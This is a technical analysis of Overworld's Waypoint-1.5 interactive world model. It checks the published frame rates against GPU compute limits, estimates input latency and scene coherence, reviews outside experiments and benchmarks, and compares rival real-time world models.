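The figures for Waypoint-1.5 in Rajpal and colleagues' technical report are 18%, 55% and 25% higher than the model card's. Software improvements could explain gains of that size. But the model card gives ordinary frames per second, while the report labels its figures latent frames per second, and one latent frame stands for four displayed frames. Taken literally, 66.3 latent frames per second would be 265 displayed frames per second, nearly five times the model card's figure for the same graphics card and number format.

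The next table gives both possible meanings of the technical report's figures for selected cards. All the figures are for the 720p version, and the last two columns use the INT8 figure.

| Graphics card | Published figure, BF16 | Published figure, INT8 | Displayed frames a second, if the unit is latent frames | Displayed frames a second, if the unit is displayed frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090 | 66.3 | 111.4 | 446 | 111 |
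| RTX 4090 | 66.6 | 72.9 | 292 | 73 |
| RTX 5070 Ti | 40.0 | 59.7 | 239 | 60 |
| RTX 3090 | 21.6 | 37.4 | 149 | 37 |
| RTX 5060 Ti | 17.7 | 31.9 | 128 | 32 |
| RTX 3070 | Out of memory | 23.2 | 93 | 23 |
| RTX 3060 | 8.8 | 15.8 | 63 | 16 |

If the figures are for latent frames, every GPU tested can run the 720p version at 60 frames a second, including the RTX 3060. Overworld would then have greatly understated the model's performance, because its model card recommends an RTX 5090 and lists an expected 56 frames a second on that GPU.

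If the measurements count displayed frames, only a few expensive cards reach 60 frames per second. The RTX 5090, the RTX 4090 and the RTX PRO 6000, a professional card that reached 132, all pass 60 in INT8. The RTX 5070 Ti just misses it. The RTX 3090 reaches only 37, although Overworld's launch post on Hugging Face includes that card in its claim of "up to 720p and 60 FPS".

Rajpal and colleagues also set a threshold of 30 latent frames a second for smooth real-time play. This is a strange choice if the unit is right, because 30 latent frames become 120 displayed frames, twice the 60 that Waypoint-1.5 needs. The extra speed could shorten the delay after a key press, but they don't give that reason. Thirty ordinary frames a second, however, is a familiar minimum for video games.

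### Checking the unit against the hardware

A graphics card can do only so many calculations a second, so it is possible to check whether it could have generated that many latent frames. In one network pass, each weight takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition for each token. The 720p version has 512 tokens per latent frame and takes four denoising steps. With 1.1 to 1.28 billion weights, that gives

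1.1 to 1.28 billion × 2 × 512 × 4 ≈ 4.5 to 5.2 trillion operations per latent frame

The lower figure includes only the weights in the attention layers and the per-token networks, while the upper figure includes the whole network, even parts that run once per frame, such as the encoder for the controls.

Multiplying this by the published BF16 figures gives the rate at which the cards would have to calculate. Nvidia lists maximum rates for three of the cards. All rates below are in trillions of operations per second.

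| | RTX 3090 | RTX 4090 | RTX 5090 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published BF16 figure, 720p | 21.6 | 66.6 | 66.3 |
| Rate needed, if the unit is latent frames | 97–113 | 300–349 | 299–348 |
| Rate needed, if the unit is displayed frames | 24–28 | 75–87 | 75–87 |
| Nvidia's maximum for BF16 | 71.2 | 165.2 | 209.5 |

If the figures count latent frames, all three cards ran faster than their maximum, with the RTX 4090 at about twice its maximum. If the figures count displayed frames, the cards ran at between a third and a little over half of their maximum, which is believable for real software.

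The 360p results support the same conclusion. The 360p version needs a quarter as many operations per latent frame as the 720p version. Rajpal and colleagues report 277.5 frames per second for it on the RTX 5090 in BF16. If those were latent frames, the card would have to perform at least 312 trillion operations a second.

Nvidia also lists a doubled maximum for networks in which a fixed share of the weights is zero, because the card can skip those. Overworld doesn't mention preparing its network in this way. The doubled rates would be just high enough for the RTX 3090 and 5090 on the count above, but that count leaves out a good deal of work. It omits the fifth pass, which fills the cache, and the comparisons between tokens. In each layer, a token compares itself with about 8,700 others and averages their values, at a cost of 4 × 2,048 operations for each one. Over 24 layers that comes to

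4 × 2,048 × 8,700 × 24 ≈ 1.7 billion operations per token

The weights account for about another 2.3 billion operations. A latent frame then takes about 10.4 trillion operations over five passes, so an RTX 5090 generating 66 latent frames a second would need about 690 trillion operations a second, which is more than its doubled maximum of 419 trillion.

Even for displayed frames, this fuller count puts the RTX 3090 and 5090 at about 80% of their normal maximum, which is high, and the RTX 4090 at 105%. Cards can run somewhat faster than the official boost speed that Nvidia uses to calculate the maximum. The benchmark may also have left out the fifth pass, or started with an almost empty cache, when tokens have fewer past frames to attend to. The RTX 4090's BF16 figure is odd in any case, because it is slightly higher than the 5090's even though the 5090's maximum is 27% higher.

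The INT8 figures are less useful for this test because, on the simple count, even 111 latent frames a second would stay within the RTX 5090's limit of 838 trillion operations a second. By Nvidia's figures, graphics cards multiply 8-bit numbers about four times as fast as 16-bit ones.

A comparison with Waypoint-1 also suggests that the BF16 figures of 56 and 66 are displayed frames per second, not latent frames. Waypoint-1's network was nearly twice as large and used 256 tokens for each displayed frame, while Waypoint-1.5 uses 128, so each displayed frame now takes roughly a quarter of the computation. Waypoint-1.5 should therefore run up to four times as fast as Waypoint-1, which ran at 20 frames a second on the RTX 5090. If the BF16 figures are displayed frames, they are 2.8 and 3.3 times Waypoint-1's speed, which fits that estimate. If 66 were latent frames, Waypoint-1.5 would be 13 times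 as fast, much more than the reduction in computation would predict.

The technical report's speeds are therefore most likely in displayed frames per second, but mislabeled. This is an inference from arithmetic, which Overworld hasn't confirmed.

The figures could also be counts of network passes, which Lapp seems to have used when he said Waypoint-1 ran at 60 frames a second. Four denoising passes produce four displayed frames, so the two counts would be equal unless the fifth pass was included. In that case, the true frame rates would be a fifth lower, at 53 and 89 for the RTX 5090 and 30 for the RTX 3090. The first and last of these are close to the model card's 56, 72 and 30, which may be a coincidence.

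Anyone with an RTX 5090 could settle most of this by timing the sample code on the model card, which runs in BF16 and requests four pictures 150 times in a loop. Excluding compilation, the loop should take two or three seconds if the card generates 66 latent frames a second, and nine or ten if it generates 66 displayed frames. The sample's last line, which saves the video, uses an undefined variable, but the loop runs before it. The saved video wouldn't show the generation speed, because the code sets it to play at 60 frames a second however long the card took to make it. Any recorded demonstration has the same limitation.

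If the frame rate counts displayed frames, an RTX 5090 in INT8 takes 36 milliseconds to generate a latent frame, or about 7 milliseconds for each of the five passes. If it counts latent frames, those times fall to 9 and 1.8 milliseconds. Overworld calls the 5 milliseconds for decoding negligible, which is more accurate in the first case, where they add about 14% to the generation time.

### The 360p version

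The smaller version exceeds 60 frames per second in INT8 on every card tested, even if its figures count displayed frames. The slowest card, the RTX 3060, reached 82 frames per second, and the RTX 3070 reached 120. In BF16 the RTX 3060 reached only 37, but the RTX 4060 Ti and 5060 Ti reached 79 and 86.

These results support Overworld's claim that the 360p version runs smoothly on ordinary gaming desktops. They are weaker evidence for laptops, which are this version's main target according to its model card. The model card gives no frame rates, and Rajpal and colleagues list no laptop chips among the ten they tested. Nvidia's laptop chips share model numbers with its desktop graphics cards, but they generally have less power available and run more slowly.

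### Why a slow card produces slow motion

In a conventional game, a low frame rate makes movement jerky but doesn't usually slow it down, because the engine measures the time since the last frame and moves the player accordingly. At 30 frames a second, each step is twice as long as at 60.

Waypoint-1.5 was trained on footage in which each latent frame covers 1/15 of a second. Rajpal and colleagues describe no input that would let a program set a longer step. If each latent frame always represents 1/15 of a second in the generated world, a graphics card has to produce 15 of them a second for that world to run at normal speed.

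The RTX 3090's 37 displayed frames per second come from only 9.3 latent frames. One second of walking along the forest path would therefore take 1.6 seconds to generate. Skipping some displayed frames would save only a little decoding time, because the network still has to generate every latent frame before it can start the next.

In the discussion under lapp0's proposal, a reviewer called philpax suggested spacing the pictures in each group evenly over the time it took to generate the group. On an RTX 3090, a group of four takes 107 milliseconds, so each picture would stay on screen for 27 milliseconds instead of 17, and movement would look even but slow.

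| Graphics card, 720p INT8 | Speed of the generated world | Time needed for a ten-second walk |
|---|---|---|
| RTX 5070 Ti | 99% | 10 seconds |
| RTX 3090 | 62% | 16 seconds |
| RTX 5060 Ti | 53% | 19 seconds |
| RTX 3070 | 39% | 26 seconds |
| RTX 3060 | 26% | 38 seconds |

In the table, the published figures are taken to be displayed frames. The threshold of 30 may therefore be too low for real-time play, since a card that just meets it would run the world at half speed.

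Turning might slow down less than walking, because the network receives mouse movement as a distance. If the program adds up all the movement since the last reading, the network on a slow card still receives the same total distance, in fewer, larger portions, and the view should turn about as far as the player intended. The player would then walk at 62% of normal speed but look around at close to full speed. However, the larger portions are equivalent to faster mouse movements, which may have been rarer in the training data.

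A fast card like the RTX 5090 can generate 111 frames a second, so the world would run at nearly twice its normal speed if Biome showed every frame as soon as it was ready. Biome therefore has to limit the frame rate, which leaves the card idle almost half the time. A developer could use that time for more denoising steps or larger frames, but the released network was trained for four steps at one size.

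### How long a key press takes to show

Frame rate measures how many pictures a system produces in a second, and delay measures how long the player waits for a response. A system can have a high frame rate and still have a long delay. *ABot-World-0* reports both measurements for a single RTX 5090, counting delay from the key press until the first picture that responds to it is ready. At its top rate of 16 frames a second, a new picture appears about every 63 milliseconds, but the delay is 1.2 seconds, long enough to produce about 19 pictures. The model generates several latent frames together and decodes them all before it shows any.

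Waypoint-1.5 generates one latent frame at a time, so its delay should be much shorter. Rajpal and colleagues say in their summary that they evaluate "interactivity through latency and throughput", but they report only throughput. They argue that the number of latent frames per second determines how responsive the system is. That number sets a lower limit on the delay, but it doesn't account for every source of delay between the keyboard and the screen.

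At normal speed, the program reads the controls 15 times a second, or every 67 milliseconds. A key press waits up to 67 milliseconds to be read, and about 33 milliseconds on average.

The network then generates the latent frame, and the autoencoder decodes it. The table below adds up the three parts in milliseconds. It assumes that the published INT8 speeds are in displayed frames per second, that the program reads the controls right before it starts each latent frame, and that decoding takes 5 milliseconds on every card, as it does on the RTX 5090.

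| Graphics card, 720p INT8 | Generating and decoding | Average wait for a reading | Average total | Longest total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090 | 41 | 33 | 74 | 108 |
| RTX 4090 | 60 | 33 | 93 | 127 |
| RTX 3090 | 112 | 54 | 166 | 219 |
| RTX 3060 | 259 | 127 | 386 | 513 |

The slower cards have longer delays because they take longer to generate a frame and read the controls less often. These figures are estimates, and they leave out delays from the keyboard, the screen, the connection between Biome and its server, and any pictures waiting in a queue. A program could save a few milliseconds by showing the pictures before it runs the pass that fills the cache. If the published speeds were counted in latent frames, the average delay for the RTX 5090 would fall to about 47 milliseconds, most of it spent waiting for the next reading of the controls.

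Overworld has advertised a much lower latency. In March 2026, its page for Biome described the Waypoint models as having "60 FPS, sub-20ms latency", and its GitHub profile uses the same phrase. By late April, about three weeks after Waypoint-1.5 was released, Overworld had removed the latency claim from the Biome page but kept the 60 frames a second.

Waypoint-1.5 reads the controls 15 times a second, or about once every 67 milliseconds, so a delay below 20 milliseconds can't be typical. Even if generating a frame took no time, only key presses in the last 20 milliseconds of each interval, about 30% of them, would meet that figure. The figure may refer to the time per displayed frame, which is 16.7 milliseconds at 60 frames a second. It also predates Waypoint-1.5. The first Waypoint read the controls for every displayed frame, but it ran at 20 frames a second, so the readings were 50 milliseconds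 apart.

A short key press can also be lost during play, as it may be in the training data. In the same discussion, philpax asked how a program should pass on the player's input now that one reading covers four frames. It could combine all the input since the last reading or send only the keys held down at that moment. lapp0's answers there don't settle the question. A program that sends only the current keys would miss a 40-millisecond tap about 40% of the time at normal speed, and more than 60% of the time on an RTX 3090. Combining the input avoids this, so developers building on WorldEngine have good reason to do it.

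### One outside experiment

*Fewer, Better Frames*, by Katarzyński (2026), a student in Poland, reports the only detailed experiment from outside the company. He ran models from the Waypoint-1.5 family on an AMD Radeon RX 9070 XT, a gaming card with 16 gigabytes of memory that Overworld doesn't support. He first tried AMD's own software for running neural networks, but it wasn't stable enough on Windows, so he converted the network to run through DirectML, Microsoft's general system for such calculations.

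The network ran more slowly than real time on this setup, so Katarzyński generated the videos in advance from scripted controls and played them back at 15 or 30 frames a second. He states that he didn't show 60 frames a second. He used nine to twelve denoising steps, although Overworld distilled the network to use four, and the extra steps alone would make it two or three times slower. The experiment shows that Waypoint-1.5 can run on an AMD card with some effort, but it can't confirm or refute Overworld's speeds on Nvidia cards.

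One of his two main setups raised the frame rate without running the network more often. The network generated 15 frames a second, and AMD's frame generation software, FSR4, inserted an extra frame between each pair. This makes movement smoother but doesn't make the controls more responsive. FSR4 needs the later frame of a pair to produce the one in between, so in live play it would have to delay the later frame by at least 33 milliseconds. A headline frame rate that included the extra frames would be an even worse guide to delay.

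Katarzyński also roughly estimated how long the view takes to start turning after the script sends the command. A program detected the start of the turn from sustained sideways movement in the middle of the picture.

| Scene | 15 generated frames a second, raised to 30 | 30 generated frames a second |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | 0.13 seconds | 1.57 seconds |
| Forest | 0.47 seconds | 1.77 seconds |
| Desert | 0.53 seconds | 2.10 seconds |
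| Sword held in view | 3.77 seconds | 2.30 seconds |

These times are on the video's own clock, so they exclude the time the card spent generating frames. They suggest that the network can keep generating frames of the old movement for a while after it receives a new command, perhaps because past frames influence it more than the controls do. A speed test would not detect this delay. Katarzyński doesn't treat the times as formal measurements of delay. The program registers movement only once it is strong and lasting, and the sword, which stays still in the middle of the view, probably misled it. The setup with 30 generated frames also gave the network a shorter history and one fewer denoising step, so the table doesn't show which change slowed the response. Both setups also differ from the released four-step configuration, so the times may not apply to Waypoint-1.5 as most people run it.

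Nobody outside Overworld seems to have published a frame rate or a delay for the released model on the Nvidia cards it supports. The delay would be simple to measure by filming the keyboard and screen together with a phone that records 240 frames a second. The video would show the time between a key press and the first movement on screen to within about 4 milliseconds. Repeating this a few dozen times would give the average and the spread, and would also reveal any lag in the network's own response to the controls.

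## How long a generated world stays coherent

A world that Waypoint-1.5 generates can lose coherence in two ways during play. It can drift, which means errors build up until the scene looks wrong, even if the player only walks straight ahead. It can also lose places the player has left, so the player goes back and finds a different place. Overworld has published no measurements of either problem.

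### Small errors that feed back

Even tiny errors can add up when each frame builds on earlier ones. Suppose every latent frame comes out 0.2% brighter than the one before. Nobody would notice the difference between two neighbouring frames. But at 15 latent frames a second, the forest path would be 35% brighter after ten seconds and about two and a half times as bright after thirty:

1.002¹⁵⁰ ≈ 1.35 and 1.002⁴⁵⁰ ≈ 2.46

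The 0.2% is a made-up figure, and real errors are less regular and sometimes cancel out. Overworld's second training stage also trains the network to work from its own flawed frames. But some damage is hard to undo. Once a tree trunk has melted into the path and the last good frame has left the context window, the network has no picture of the trunk to work from.

### A door left for twenty seconds

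Suppose a player looks at a green door at one end of a corridor for ten seconds, turns around, explores the other end for a while, and turns back. The table shows how many past frames containing the door the network can still access, based on the window sizes in Overworld's code and assuming a very quick turn.

| Time spent looking away | In the 18 local layers | In the 6 long-range layers |
|---|---|---|
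| 0.5 seconds | 7 or 8 frames | about 15 frames |
| 3 seconds | none | about 10 frames |
| 6 seconds | none | about 5 frames |
| 20 seconds | none | none |

If the player looks away from the door at one end of a corridor for half a second, the network can copy the door from recent frames. After three seconds, only a quarter of the layers can attend to frames that show it. The last of those frames leaves the window after about eight and a half seconds, so if the player turns back after twenty seconds, every frame in the window shows the other end of the corridor.

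The network also receives no running total of mouse movements, only the current one, so it can't reliably work out that this half-turn leads back to the door. It may well generate a door anyway, because corridors usually have them, but the new door could be brown or a metre further along. The green door's colour and position could survive only as traces in the stored keys and values of later frames.

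A longer window might not be enough to fix this. Overworld's pretraining clips last at most 12.8 seconds, so the network could not have learned from them that the same door should still be there after twenty seconds out of view.

### Overworld's warnings and its claim of stability

Besides drift and collapse, Overworld warns on its model card of "unstable geometry, object persistence failures, or implausible motion". On the forest path, unstable geometry could mean the path widens or bends as the player approaches. An object persistence failure could be a lantern that passes behind a tree and never comes out. On the card, Overworld also credits the larger training set with better coherence "over longer interactions", but doesn't give a length or a score.

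Rajpal and colleagues sound more confident in the technical report, where they describe long rollouts as stable and write in a caption that the model maintains "visual coherence and scene consistency over long horizons". Their evidence is seven example rollouts, five of them shown as five stills each. The captions omit how much time passes between stills, how the researchers chose the examples, and whether the player ever returns to an earlier view. Stills also can't show flicker, or an object that disappears and comes back between one still and the next.

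The warning and the claim can both be true if most rollouts stay stable and some collapse. But Overworld hasn't said how often rollouts collapse, or after how many seconds.

### Fewer frames with more context

The most detailed outside evidence on drift comes from Katarzyński's experiment on an AMD RX 9070 XT. He tested whether a limited amount of computing is better used to generate more frames or better ones. He used four scenes: a forest path, a landscape with a sword held in view, a desert road and a snowy track. For each, he made two videos of about 15 seconds from the same seed image and scripted controls.

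The first video ran at 15 generated frames a second, which FSR4 raised to 30, with ten denoising steps per generated frame and a context setting of 384. The second ran at about 30 generated frames a second, with nine steps per frame and a context setting of 128 in the forest and 112 elsewhere. The context settings are presumably on the same scale as the 512 frames on Overworld's model card, which would mean the first video had three quarters of the full context and the second a quarter or less.

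The two forest videos looked alike at first. By the middle of the run, the one with less context had a warmer tint, its trees were blurring into unstable vertical shapes, and the path was losing its outline. Near the end, the one with more context still showed a recognisable path through a wood. In the low-context desert video, the cactuses lost their edges and the horizon became unsteady. Snow was difficult for both setups, but blocky reflections appeared sooner with less context.

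In the low-context sword video, the sword outlasted the landscape around it. That makes sense because the sword is in every past frame, so even a short context window always includes it.

Katarzyński also compared neighbouring frames using two scores. LPIPS estimates how different two pictures look to a person, so a lower score means less change. SSIM compares their structure, and a higher score means they are more alike. The table gives results for both videos sampled 15 times a second, which leaves out the frames FSR4 inserted.

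| Scene | LPIPS, more context | LPIPS, less context | SSIM, more context | SSIM, less context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forest | 0.075 | 0.093 | 0.505 | 0.540 |
| Sword | 0.066 | 0.075 | 0.573 | 0.578 |
| Desert | 0.059 | 0.077 | 0.653 | 0.639 |
| Snow | 0.076 | 0.096 | 0.636 | 0.632 |

More context scores better on LPIPS in every scene, by 12% to 23%. SSIM results are mixed, with less context scoring slightly better in the forest and sword scenes. Katarzyński suggests that the frames in the first video are further apart in time, so more of the scene has really changed between them. But the frames in both samples are a fifteenth of a second apart, so this explanation holds only if the scenes moved at different speeds.

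Neither score measures drift directly. A frozen picture would score perfectly on both, and a scene that slowly changed into a different place would score almost as well. The descriptions of the videos are therefore more relevant evidence, but they rest on Katarzyński's judgement alone. He chose the scenes himself and presumably knew which video was which when he compared them.

The comparison also can't show that the longer context caused the difference. The first video had an extra denoising step per frame and about half as many generated frames, so its errors had fewer chances to feed back. In a separate run of the sword scene, he raised the context to 512 and the steps to 12. The result looked worse than with a context of 384 and 10 steps, though still better than the low-context version. He speculates that the extra context increased the influence of the motionless sword at the expense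 of the moving background.

These results, like the response times from the same experiment, are only a rough guide for someone playing the released model. The setup ran slower than real time and used at least nine denoising steps instead of the official four, so a player using the official settings could see the forest break up earlier or later than Katarzyński did.

### A benchmark that includes Waypoint-1.5

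Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested Waypoint-1.5 and five other interactive world models in *WMEval*. The researchers, from the University of California San Diego and the game-engine company Unity, built nine scenes in Unity's engine. They ran the same actions in the engine and in each model, then compared each model's video with the engine's. Most results are averages of five runs.

One test measures how each part of the picture moves between sampled frames. In the two scenes where Hu and colleagues scored Waypoint-1.5, the direction of movement was close to the engine's, at 0.94 and 0.97 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The size of the movement was less accurate, so the view may move too far or not far enough. The total error was about half the length of the true movement in both scenes, compared with 16% and 34% for LingBot-World, an open model.

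Another test sends the camera around a dining table in sunlight and follows the shadows.

| Measure | Waypoint-1.5 | The other five models |
|---|---|---|
| Frames with the table still in view | 100% | 14–100% |
| Typical change in shadow direction per frame | 2.3° | 2.4–23.2° |
| Change in shadow shape (lower is better) | 4.6 | 5.8–11.4 |
| Disagreement between shadows about the sun's direction | 98° | 59–77° |

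Waypoint-1.5's shadows were the steadiest, but their directions were the least consistent with a single sun. In a real scene, the shadows of the toaster and the chair point the same way. The last row gives the circular standard deviation, which measures how widely a set of directions is spread. By the usual formula, Waypoint-1.5's 98° corresponds to an agreement of about 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the best model's 59° to about 0.59. Each shadow carries over smoothly from the previous frame, but nothing in the network's design ties them all to one light source. Hu and colleagues point out that objects a model invents can add to the disagreement.

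The perfect score for keeping the table in view is good evidence against rapid collapse, since Matrix-Game 2.0 and 3.0 lost the table in more than three quarters of frames. It is weaker evidence of memory, because the measure counts only whether the table is on screen, and a model that moved the camera less than instructed would also score well.

In a third test, the camera turned for ten seconds while the language model GPT-5.4 checked 18 frames against a written description of the scene. In first-person view, Waypoint-1.5 scored 0.93 out of 1 on a giant chessboard, nearly matching the best model. In a field of yellow balls, it scored 0.75, while Google's Project Genie scored 0.98. Most of the loss came from the surroundings, which scored 0.65, compared with 0.90 for the objects. This fits Overworld's observation that its models are worse at inventing new scenery than at continuing what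 is already in view. The comparison is a little unfair, however, because Waypoint-1.5 takes no text and so had no access to what the description said about areas outside the seed image.

In another test by Hu and colleagues, the camera turns a full circle and a program checks whether objects and characters are still the same. Project Genie scored 76% for keeping a billiard ball recognisable after small camera movements and 30% over the full circle. Hu and colleagues included only models whose controls suited each task, and Waypoint-1.5 is absent from this test, which requires a steerable third-person camera. The benchmark therefore has no result for the green door, and its rollouts are deliberately short.

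### Impressions from a player

Detailed accounts by players are scarce. On the product-launch site Product Hunt, a user called zaczuo wrote in April that Waypoint-1.5 was one of the first generated worlds to feel like a playable first-person action game. The user praised the shooting, smoothness and quick response, but found the weapon switching odd-looking and a few enemies unintentionally funny.

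This account is much more positive than the two on Hacker News about Waypoint-1, and it suggests that the first few moments of play have improved. But it is one enthusiastic comment on a launch page, and zaczuo doesn't say how long the sessions lasted or what happened when they returned to an earlier spot. A shooting game also suits the model well, since the gun stays on screen and players mostly push forward.

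### How to test a return visit

The basic test of coherence is to move the camera away and back, then compare the view before and after. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *WorldCrafter*, did this with 725 videos for each model they tested. One of their measures, PSNR, compares the two pictures pixel by pixel, and a higher score means a closer match. The eight existing models matched poorly, scoring between 10.4 and 14.1 decibels. A score of 14 corresponds to a typical error of about 50 on a colour scale of 0 to 255. Their own model, which adds a dedicated memory, reached 18.0, or an error of about 32. They didn't test Waypoint-1.5.

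A low score of this kind can have causes other than forgetting. If the model turns the camera 170 degrees instead of 180, the pictures won't line up even if the door is unchanged. This matters for Waypoint-1.5 because it learned from hundreds of games that probably had different mouse sensitivities, so the same mouse movement may not always turn the view by the same angle. To account for such errors, *WorldProbe* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs the camera's path from the generated video and looks for moments when the camera was near an earlier position. It compares frames at least eight seconds apart, and eight seconds is almost the length of Waypoint-1.5's window.

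General drift can also lower the score. If the whole world has turned orange, the door will look different even if it is in the right place. *R2M-Bench* (2026) accounts for this by comparing each return with two other pairs of frames from the same video, one pair equally far apart in time and one pair close together. Suppose the view on return is 60% similar to the original, and two unrelated moments twenty seconds apart are 55% similar. Most of the resemblance on return then comes from the general look of the place.

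*SceneMemBench* (2026) separates the two problems more directly. In one version of its test, the model receives real footage of the earlier visit and generates only the return, so its own errors have little time to build up. In the other, the model generates the whole journey, as it would in play. The first version would probably work with Waypoint-1.5, because Overworld's model card lists both video and a single image as possible starting points. The benchmark also tests turning in a full circle and walking forward before looking back, which both suit the door example.

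Other benchmarks test harder cases. *WorldMemBench* (2026) sends the camera back to the same place several times, and the nine models it tested got worse after the first return. *MemoBench* (Chen et al., 2026) checks whether something that was changing when it left the view has changed by the right amount when it reappears. A model that brought back a walking dog in the same pose would fail that test.

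Drift has to be measured differently, with repeated scores throughout a long run. *WorldRoamBench* (2026) evaluates visual drift over interactions of 10 to 60 seconds. Wang and colleagues tested ten models, though not Waypoint-1.5, by having an AI agent steer each one for up to three minutes and calculating how quickly its scores fell. On a visual quality scale from 0 to 1, ABot-World lost about 0.33 a minute and LingBot-World v2 lost 0.06. Matrix-Game 3.0's visual quality rose slightly while a separate score for the content of its scenes fell, so high visual quality doesn't prove that a world is still coherent.

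Good short-term results don't guarantee good long-term ones. In one set of scenes in *WorldMark* (2026), three models scored 92 to 94 on the benchmark's local memory measure but only 34 to 59 on its global memory measure. Models can also look stable by barely moving. *WanderBench* (2026), which tests models that start from a recorded video, found that models with better picture quality tended to follow camera instructions less well.

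For Waypoint-1.5, the most useful test would vary how long the player looks away from the door. A script could show the network 100 different scenes for nine seconds each, turn the camera away for 0.5, 3, 6 or 20 seconds, and turn it back. With two seconds of video after each return, that comes to about two hours of play, which an RTX 5090 should generate in roughly two hours. The test would need *R2M-Bench*'s extra pairs of frames to allow for drift, and the reconstructed camera path that Wang and colleagues use to allow for inaccurate turns.

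If the context window sets the limit, the match should worsen once the player has looked away for more than a second and be little better than chance after twenty seconds. A close match at that point would mean the stored keys and values preserve much more of the past than the window sizes suggest.

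## Other real-time world models and the hardware they need

When Overworld released Waypoint-1.5 in April 2026, most comparable systems ran in data centres. By December, at least four others could generate a world on a single gaming graphics card, though each makes a different trade-off to do so.

### Worlds streamed from a data centre

The best-known cloud system is Google DeepMind's Genie 3, previewed in August 2025. *Project Genie* (Rivas, Breece and Chambers, 2026) announced a prototype that lets US subscribers to Google's AI Ultra plan try it. Genie 3 produces 720p video at 24 frames a second. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's Genie 3 generates interactive 3D worlds that stay consistent* reports that it draws on up to a minute of past detail and that its worlds stay consistent for several minutes. The prototype is more limited, with a 60-second limit and some lag in the controls, according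 to Quantum Zeitgeist's *Google DeepMind Launches Project Genie Prototype To Create Model Worlds*.

Google has since announced an extension to Genie that adds real places from Street View. According to heise online's *Like 2021 with LLMs*, the Genie team is thinking more about robotics and disaster simulation than about games. Genie 3 still seems to be the latest version, since research papers from October 2026 don't mention a Genie 4.

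World Labs, a startup co-founded by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, has shown two systems that let people move a camera through a scene. *RTFM* (2025) describes a model that runs on one H100, an Nvidia data-centre chip. *Frameboy* (2026) is a browser demonstration of a much larger model called Atlas. It streams up to 15 frames a second from the cloud, and World Labs says that it needs a powerful server and "is not cheap".

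Runway, a company that makes video generators, offers the widest range of actions. In its GWM Worlds 2, the user describes a place, its characters and its rules in text, then types what should happen next (a sword slash, a spoken reply, a flood) while moving the camera. Runway's *Introducing GWM Worlds 2* (2026) lists the output as 720p video at 24 frames a second, with sound. Sessions have no preset length, whereas *Introducing GWM-1* (2025) listed a maximum of two minutes for the previous generation.

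Several Chinese companies publish downloadable models, including Skywork AI's Matrix-Game series and Tencent's HY-World line. Hu and colleagues explain that HY-World 2.0 builds explicit 3D scenes, while HY-WorldPlay (also known as HY-World 1.5) generates interactive video, as Waypoint-1.5 does. Nvidia's open SANA-WM has 2.6 billion parameters and was trained from the start to make 60-second videos with camera control, according to *Dream machine* (2026). *MoWorld* (2026) reports up to 50 frames a second on neural processing units, which are chips designed for neural networks, instead of graphics cards.

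### Worlds generated on one gaming card

ABot-World-0 generates larger frames than Waypoint-1.5 on an RTX 5090, but only 16 a second and with a delay of more than a second. It needs about 19 gigabytes of graphics memory. In *DreamForge-World 0.1 Preview*, Ayupov and Markov-Tsoy (2026) describe a system from a small laboratory in Kazakhstan that reaches 14 to 15 frames a second at 480p on an RTX 4090. Unlike Waypoint-1.5, it accepts new text prompts during a session. They say that its memory is incomplete and its quality is below the best.

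The smallest is a 516-million-parameter model from a project called lucidml. *A Deep Neural Network that turns Any Image into a Playable Game!* (abhisheksensharma, 2026) shows favourite clips from live sessions on an RTX 5090, started from pictures found through Google's image search and steered by keyboard. The post gives no frame rate or resolution, and one clip plays at double speed, so the video can't substitute for a performance measurement. An 800-million-parameter model was nearly finished at the time.

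*Matrix-Game 4.0* (Zhang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes Waypoint-1.5's closest rival on speed, which works quite differently. A conventional game engine runs the game and draws a crude version of each frame, with boxes for buildings and a cylinder topped by a sphere for each tree. A video network then adds the detail. The engine keeps track of walls, health and collisions, so the network only has to make the frames look good. On an RTX 5090, the network generates 83 frames a second at 480p.

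| System and developer | Date | Picture | Frames a second | Hardware | Control | Memory | Weights to download |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waypoint-1.5, Overworld | Apr 2026 | 1,024 × 512 | 56–111 | One RTX 5090 (slower on older cards) | Keyboard, mouse | Window of 8.5 seconds | Yes |
| Matrix-Game 4.0, Skywork AI | Oct 2026 | 864 × 480 | 57–83 | One RTX 5090 | Keys, text | Game engine, saved frames | Yes |
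| ABot-World-0, ABot-World Team | July 2026 | 1,280 × 704 | Up to 16 | One RTX 5090 | Keyboard | Limited window, picture of the character | – |
| DreamForge-World 0.1, DreamForge AI Lab | June 2026 | 480p | 14–15 | One RTX 4090 | Keyboard, mouse, text | – | – |
| 516M model, lucidml | June 2026 | – | – | One RTX 5090 | Keyboard | – | – |
| Genie 3, Google DeepMind | Aug 2025 | 720p | 24 | Google's servers | Keys, text | Up to a minute of past detail | No |
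| RTFM, World Labs | Oct 2025 | – | – | One H100 | Camera | Stored views of the scene | No |
| Frameboy, World Labs | Nov 2026 | – | Up to 15 | Cloud servers | Camera | Stored views of the scene | No |
| GWM Worlds 2, Runway | Sept 2026 | 720p | 24 | – | Text, camera | – | No |
| Matrix-Game 3.5, Skywork AI | Aug 2026 | – | – | – | Camera | Patches of past frames placed in 3D | Yes |
| HY-WorldPlay, Tencent | 2026 paper | – | – | – | Keys, camera | Past frames chosen by camera position | Yes |
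| WorldCrafter, Tencent | Sept 2026 | – | 16 | Four GPUs | Camera | Past frames condensed by a 3D-aware network | – |

A dash marks a missing detail. The frame rates don't form a ranking, because the developers measured their own systems on different hardware and at different picture sizes. The same frame rate can also produce different playing speeds. At 16 frames a second, a model trained on video at that rate shows the world at normal speed, but Waypoint-1.5 would run at about a quarter of normal speed.

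### Does anything beat Waypoint-1.5 on the same card?

Multiplying frame rate by picture size gives a fairer comparison between models on one card. Matrix-Game 4.0 generates about 35 million pixels a second on an RTX 5090:

83.4 × 864 × 480 ≈ 34.6 million

Waypoint-1.5 in INT8 generates 38 million pixels per second at the model card's frame rate, or 58 million at the technical report's, if that rate counts displayed frames. ABot-World-0 generates about 14 million. On the cheaper RTX 5070 Ti, Matrix-Game 4.0 reaches 58 frames per second, while Waypoint-1.5 reaches about 60 with frames a quarter larger. No open model with published figures on these cards generates more pixels per second than Waypoint-1.5, although its lead over Matrix-Game 4.0 is small by the model card's numbers.

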